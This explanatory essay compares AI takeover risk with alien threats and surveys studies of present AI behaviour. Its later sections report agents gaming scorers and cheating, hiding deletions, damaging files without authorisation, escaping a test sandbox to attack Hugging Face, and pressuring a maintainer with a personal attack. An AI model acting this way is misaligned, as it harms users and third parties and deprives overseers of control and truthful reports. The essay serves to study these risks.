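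The stronger side could also replace its trading partners. Soares argues that a capable enough AI would take people apart when it could turn the material into better partners, or into machines that didn't need paying. Trade could therefore protect people for a while, but less and less as the AI's advantage grew.

### Reasons that need no kindness

A stronger party that had no use for people's work might still want to study them. *Epistle to the successor*, an open letter to a future AI, advises the AI to preserve the biosphere because it will know much more later and may regret the loss. Bringing back a dead biosphere might take more resources than keeping the living one, and the people the AI brought back would have less reason to trust it.

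Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take so little of the Sun's output that even a small chance of benefit could justify it. Suppose there is one chance in a million that life on Earth will prove to be worth a thousandth of the Sun's output. The expected value is a billionth of that output, about twice the sunlight the Earth receives.

But a scientist doesn't need to preserve the whole planet, since a detailed record and some frozen samples might be enough. Human scientists have killed many animals that interested them and kept the bodies in museums. The astronomer John Ball suggested in 1973 that aliens might be running the Earth as a laboratory, and called his own idea "morbid" and "grotesque". Curiosity makes it more likely that something of humanity would survive, but it doesn't make it likely that people would be free or comfortable.

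Fear of retaliation gives the stronger side even less reason to spare the weaker one, because the weaker side in a windshield case can't do much damage. If it could do some damage, the stronger side might have a motive to strike first. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humanity to almost nothing using much less than a trillionth of its resources, which would leave it little reason to placate people or to kill them.

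#### What others might think

An indifferent power might still spare the weaker party if it feared how its equals would react. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires were going to find out. Similarly, an AI that destroyed the species that built it might look like a bad partner to any alien AI it met later, and it would take a very long time to be sure that there weren't any.

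Other readers answered that powerful strangers might see humans as little different from rocks, in which case they wouldn't think worse of an AI for destroying humans. They might even distrust an AI that was kind to creatures that couldn't repay it, because it would seem easy to exploit. Whether an AI would need to spare humanity to have a good reputation therefore depends on what the strangers value.

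Aliens might also pay for humans to be preserved. Soares accepts that an AI could plausibly store records of human brains and sell them to aliens who wanted them. Some writers extend this idea to trade between parties that can never meet or communicate, and instead predict each other's behaviour. Greenblatt thinks this could work even if only a small fraction of powerful civilisations cared about humanity, provided the AI took such bargains seriously. Soares has found one version of the idea to be "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

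In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) describes in general terms how distant powers might matter. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whoever has the most influence at the largest scale. The host might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

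The host could influence places it never reaches. If an AI cares about what happens in a distant region the host controls, and the host can predict what the AI will do, the host can treat that region better or worse depending on its prediction. An AI that understands this has a selfish reason to follow the host's norms. Anyone who expects to come within the host's reach later has a more direct reason.

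Even if all of that is right, the norms might not protect the weak. Bostrom's list of ways the host could divide influence includes giving each civilisation one vote, but also giving powerful ones more. Much of Bostrom's paper warns humans not to insist on their own interests at everyone else's expense. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that the idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what AIs and aliens would want and whether they would reason alike, and asks whether it is mostly unfalsifiable. A very cautious AI might devote a billionth of its resources to the possibility that somebody is watching and disapproves of cruelty, but it would also have to consider that the watcher might prefer something else.

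### Whether old civilisations must be benevolent

Some people think the fourth premise is false of any civilisation old enough to be dangerous. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that long-lived civilisations must be cooperative. A planet that sends out colonies soon loses control of them, and they may grow stronger than it is. It can then survive only by getting on with its neighbours, who defend one another against aggressors. Borisenko adds that attacking anyone for materials makes no sense, because shipping materials between stars costs more than they are worth.

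This is a reasonable argument for peace among equals, but the windshield argument is about the powerless. A civilisation can keep its promises to neighbours who could hurt it and still ignore those who couldn't. Countries have often respected treaties with one another while taking land from people too weak to have one enforced. Shipping costs are also irrelevant if the newcomers intend to use the Sun where it is.

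Borisenko's better reason for hope is that the neighbours would have an interest in stopping a reckless expansion before it reached them, and might save a young civilisation in the process. He expects them to destroy self-copying probes and to contact young civilisations in time to help them avoid disaster. But he predicts that such a civilisation very probably exists within 100 light years, and nobody has found one. (He puts this down to searching for the wrong kind of signal, a laser flash lasting about a day and repeated every decade or so.) He accepts there would be rare exceptions, including young civilisations that wrongly believe they are alone and begin a "careless expansion".

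A similar idea is the zoo hypothesis, which Ball proposed in 1973 to explain why nobody has heard from aliens. In his account, they know about the Earth but keep away so that life here can develop naturally. If they also kept others away, the Earth would be protected like a guarded nature reserve.

The usual objection to a rule of leaving the Earth alone is that every civilisation has to obey it. If each of n civilisations independently has a chance q of obeying, the chance that they all do is qⁿ. If q is 99%, the result is 37% for a hundred civilisations and 0.004% for a thousand. Factions within each civilisation lower the chance further.

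Defenders answer that the civilisations might not be independent. The oldest could be 100 million years ahead of the next, long enough to impose its rules on everyone who came later, or to leave behind machines that did so. The Earth's safety would then depend on one civilisation's preferences instead of thousands of separate decisions, and on how well that civilisation or its machines could police a whole galaxy. The astronomer Duncan Forgan has suggested that there might be several cliques, each with its own rules, instead of one galactic club.

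The Earth's long history fits the hypothesis, since nobody has taken the Sun in 4.6 billion years, but it fits equally well with nobody being near enough to take it. Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch suggested in 2024 that humanity may be able to test the hypothesis within about half a century by ruling out the ways a technological civilisation in the galaxy could hide.

Even if nearly all old civilisations were benevolent, the ones that arrived here might not be typical. Suppose that out of a thousand civilisations, 990 are careful and 10 are careless. If only 10 of the careful ones expand but all of the careless ones do, half of the expanding civilisations are careless.

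## Where aliens and AI differ as threats

People have no say in what aliens are like, but they decide which AIs to build. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). His shortest argument for worrying about AI is that it would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He compares this to learning that aliens are on their way. Either would be scary, but he calls the argument far from airtight, partly because "we get to build the aliens in question".

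Grace Kind (2025), in *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, considers the comparison flawed for the same reason. Kind lists seven ways in which aliens might wipe out humanity, including wrecking its habitat for resources and killing people inadvertently through indifference or ignorance. Only infection with alien germs has no obvious counterpart for AI. The damage would therefore be much the same, and the threats differ mostly in how they begin and what people can do beforehand.

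| | Advanced aliens | AI built on Earth | Effect on the chance that the AI destroys people through indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Probably many millions of light years | None | Raises it |
| Makers | Strangers, or nobody | The people at risk | Lowers it, if they use the opportunity |
| The gap in capability | Complete on arrival | Opens in stages | Lowers it at first |
| Knowledge of humans | Perhaps none | Learned from human writing | Lowers it slightly |
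| Reason to fear humans | Hardly any | They could switch it off or build a rival | Lowers it, but adds the danger of a deliberate attack |
| Source of values | Evolution, at least originally | Training | Disputed |

### Building an AI, or refusing to

AI is a much more urgent danger than aliens because a superintelligence would start here and would only need to grow. By Hanson's estimates, a grabby alien civilisation is unlikely to reach Earth for tens of millions of years.

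However, people can shape an AI's goals, test it and refuse to use it. Refusal works only if every developer refuses. The zoo hypothesis has the same weakness, since it needs every alien civilisation to leave us alone, but far fewer parties have to agree about AI. Developers can also inspect one another's computers. If each of six developers has a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 94%. But a company that expects a rival to go ahead is probably much less likely than that to hold back. If the chance for each developer is 80%, the chance that all six hold back falls to 26%.

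Well-meaning developers might not know what to ask for, either. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it obeyed. An ant that could give people orders might ask for sugar, but it could hardly ask them to reroute a road, because it has no idea what a road is.

An AI's lead over people would open in stages, while aliens would arrive with theirs complete. Today's AIs run on electricity and chips that people supply, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have a selfish reason to keep people alive. Magnus Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even the largest technology companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend entirely on the rest of it. He also doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to faster progress. Suppose their work takes up a share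 s of the time needed to develop a better AI, and machines learn to do it instantly. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

which is only 2 if s is a half, but 10 if s is 90%.

Slow progress would give people time to notice that an AI was indifferent and correct it. But Carlsmith finds very fast progress worryingly plausible, and the protection would end once machines could run the mines, power stations and chip factories themselves.

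### What an AI would know about people

Aliens might not recognise humans as intelligent, but an AI that had learned from human writing would almost certainly do so. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with *Grizzly Man*, Werner Herzog's documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaska's grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. Herzog saw only "the overwhelming indifference of nature" in the faces of the bears Treadwell had filmed. Carlsmith argues that a superintelligence, by contrast, would understand people better than they understand themselves and could be charming if it needed to be.

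That understanding would prevent some accidents, but it would not make the AI care. It may even make indifference harder to detect. Treadwell's critics said he treated bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith thinks AIs will instead wear human costumes, because companies train them to seem human and pretending may benefit the AIs.

An AI might also know all about people and still fail to see that they matter. In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider suggests that how much an AI values people may depend on whether it is conscious. A conscious AI could infer from its own experience that people have experiences too, while an unconscious one might see no reason to value them. Schneider thinks a superintelligence might well lack consciousness because it would be more efficient without it, much as an experienced driver no longer has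 to concentrate on a familiar road. This is speculative, and consciousness doesn't guarantee kindness, since whalers were conscious and still killed whales.

### A motive the windshield lacks

Humans could obstruct an AI far more than a mature alien civilisation. They could switch it off, restrict it or build a competitor, so the AI might harm them on purpose to stop them. This motive probably increases the total danger from AI, though it makes indifference a smaller part of that danger.

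Anthropic (2026), an AI company, describes a small example. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected a change proposed by an AI agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser). The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This hostility was strategic, and he faced it because he had the power to refuse. As long as people kept that power, they could also use it to bargain with an AI.

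### Evolved values and trained values

Soares thinks people should expect worse from a badly made AI than from aliens. In a 2022 essay written with Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, he very roughly estimated that if humans never built a superintelligence, there was a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that an alien-built AI would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control of their part of the universe.

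Across all three cases, Soares and Bensinger's figures imply about a 42% chance of a future with little or no conscious experience. Soares put the chance of such a future at about 90% if the AI taking over was one that humans had built with the wrong goals. If an alien-built AI would be equally bad, that case accounts for 27 of the 42 percentage points, so the chance if evolved aliens took over is at most about 30%.

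He reasons that evolution may have made some aliens kind, as it did humans, but that training an AI doesn't repeat the history that produced human kindness. Humans' ancestors depended on more than their close family and couldn't calculate what each kindness would gain them. They also advanced too quickly for natural selection to remove the surplus kindness.

These numbers measure how good the universe would be afterwards, though, not whether humans would survive. Soares also guessed that most aliens would not be glad to find us, and that many would trade grudgingly with equals but kill anyone weaker. Evolved kindness might therefore do little to protect a young civilisation. Training at least aims, however imperfectly, to make an AI treat humans well, whereas aliens would have evolved without any contact with humans.

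The contrast may not hold, because advanced aliens could be AIs themselves. Schneider suggests that a civilisation may take only a few hundred years to go from biological to artificial minds. If so, nearly every civilisation old enough to reach Earth has already made the change. Naudé reaches the same conclusion by assuming that Earth's history is typical. If humans are about to build a superintelligence that spreads through the galaxy, others have presumably done it already.

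An alien AI would combine the worst of both cases, since humans couldn't shape its goals and it would have learned nothing from human writing. It might still be kind if its makers were kind and had built it well. Naudé recommends speeding up AI development as a precaution against alien AI. This is weak advice if the nearest expansion is tens of millions of years away, because humanity could spend a century making its own AI safe and lose almost nothing. Schneider is more cautious and concludes that people shouldn't deliberately signal to the stars until they are confident that superintelligence is no threat.

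### Whether present AIs give weight to people

Researchers have tested many AIs, which they can't do with aliens. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 2,440 short management problems. Each set a target, such as beating the industry's average efficiency by 10%, and offered two options. In 1,428 of the problems, one option met the target but harmed people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, while the other did worse on the target but avoided the harm. In the remaining 1,012, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. These problems were a control, because a model that avoids damaging furniture as often as it avoids hurting people isn't showing much concern for people.

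Simhi and colleagues also repeated the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered.

| Model | Spared people | Spared objects | Spared people when told that nothing else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 87% | 90% |

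(The figures for objects include any cases in which a model refused to choose.)

The models that harmed people could mostly identify the harm. Simhi and colleagues asked them to rate the options on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant that the option favouring the target was much more harmful and 4 was neutral. Human raters averaged 2.14. Qwen-3-8B averaged 1.07, the lowest of any model, yet it spared people least often. This is much closer to indifference than to non-recognition.

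The models did give people some weight, however. All of them spared people more often when the harmful option would affect 15% of people instead of 5%. Several, including GPT-4o and Gemini, chose the harmful option more often when the benefit was 50% instead of 10%. They behaved roughly like the agent in the regional model, which spares a region only when the weight w exceeds the gain from exploiting it.

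Claude Sonnet 4's results are harder to interpret. It nearly always spared people, but it spared the furniture nearly as often, so it may have been avoiding anything that looked like harm. *CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning in language models, supports that reading. Even when the instructions called for the least total harm, models tended to avoid directly harming a person, which *CORDA* attributes to habits from safety training. The habit is useful, but it might not stop an AI from doing harm that builds up gradually, such as overheating the air with waste heat.

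These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the problems were artificial and offered no third option. A human manager would often look for a way to meet the target without hurting anyone.

### Damage that nobody asked for

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, provide evidence about side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that an agent would complete while damaging something else. One AI made a small, innocent-looking change to an ordinary coding task and wrote a hidden check for a particular kind of damage. Another AI then attempted the task. If it did no damage or failed the task, the first AI revised the change, with up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 tasks that an agent had completed while doing the damage, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that AI judges rated highest.

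They then gave those tasks to four newer agents. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks but did the damage in 58%, and they completed only 37% without doing it. One task was to add the contents of one file to another with a script that could run repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent solved this by emptying the first file, which nobody had asked it to change.

We can infer little about ordinary use from the 58%, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent had already gone wrong. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate from 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, which also contained traps. Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included changes that the user had not authorised. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, although the models had been instructed to ask. The models also made such changes about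 twice as often to linked items, such as one meeting in a series, as to standalone ones. The study counted every unauthorised change, whether or not it would have hurt anyone.

Similar damage happens outside tests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined users' reports of files that agents had damaged or exposed. Agents had deleted something in 39% of the reports, and in 42% the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the reports made clear whether the affected users knew about the harm, 8% remained unaware of it. The true share is presumably higher, since unnoticed damage is seldom reported.

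These cases resemble the robot and the vase. The agent could have checked whether the text was already there with a line or two of code, so even a slight concern for the user's files should have led it to check. But it may not have realised that the user wanted to keep the file. Boran (2026), in *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, favours this kind of explanation and would rather people worked on safeguards than told dystopian stories. The OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a bleaker finding, that desktop agents often ignore safety and context, deleting databases and disabling firewalls as they pursue a task.

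If Boran is right, the problem should shrink as agents become more competent. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this, since the older Claude Opus 4.8 did the damage in 72% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 56%. But all four agents were stronger than every model used in building the test, and the best of them still did the damage in about half the tasks.

### Cheating

An agent cheats when it gets a good score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure. Cheating usually hurts nobody, but it suggests that the agent gives little weight to why people wanted the job done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most of the models did not admit it when asked.

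Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more results, including 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates are imprecise because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated rate is 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan paid for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

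One scenario resembles the anthill in the valley on a small scale. Gray Swan asked an agent to free some space in storage that several teams shared. To do so, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

Faisal also describes a real attack from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the isolated system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. They seem to have been trying to get a better score, so they probably caused the damage without malice, though hardly by accident.

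*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a warning that cheating on small tasks is a bad sign for settings where more is at stake. But the differences between models also suggest that developers can reduce cheating. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Nobody will be able to correct an alien civilisation's faults by releasing a better version.

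### From today's models to a superintelligence

In Simhi and colleagues' problems, managers had to give up a large benefit to spare people. Sparing the Earth might take only a billionth of a superintelligence's resources, so a model that fails their test might still make that much smaller sacrifice. The results therefore don't settle the dispute over slight concern. The coding agents are a more worrying precedent in this respect because they did damage they could have avoided with almost no effort, although they may not have noticed it.

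Low rates of bad behaviour are less reassuring for a system that acts very often. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks, and each task is independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

A perfect record would also not rule out future failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

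That calculation assumes the trials resemble the situation people are worried about, which they can't fully do. The most important choice would come when an AI could take over the world and knew it, and nobody can safely test that. Researchers can simulate it, but a capable AI might see through the simulation and behave well until the opportunity was real. Simhi and colleagues found that some models' answers already showed awareness of being tested.
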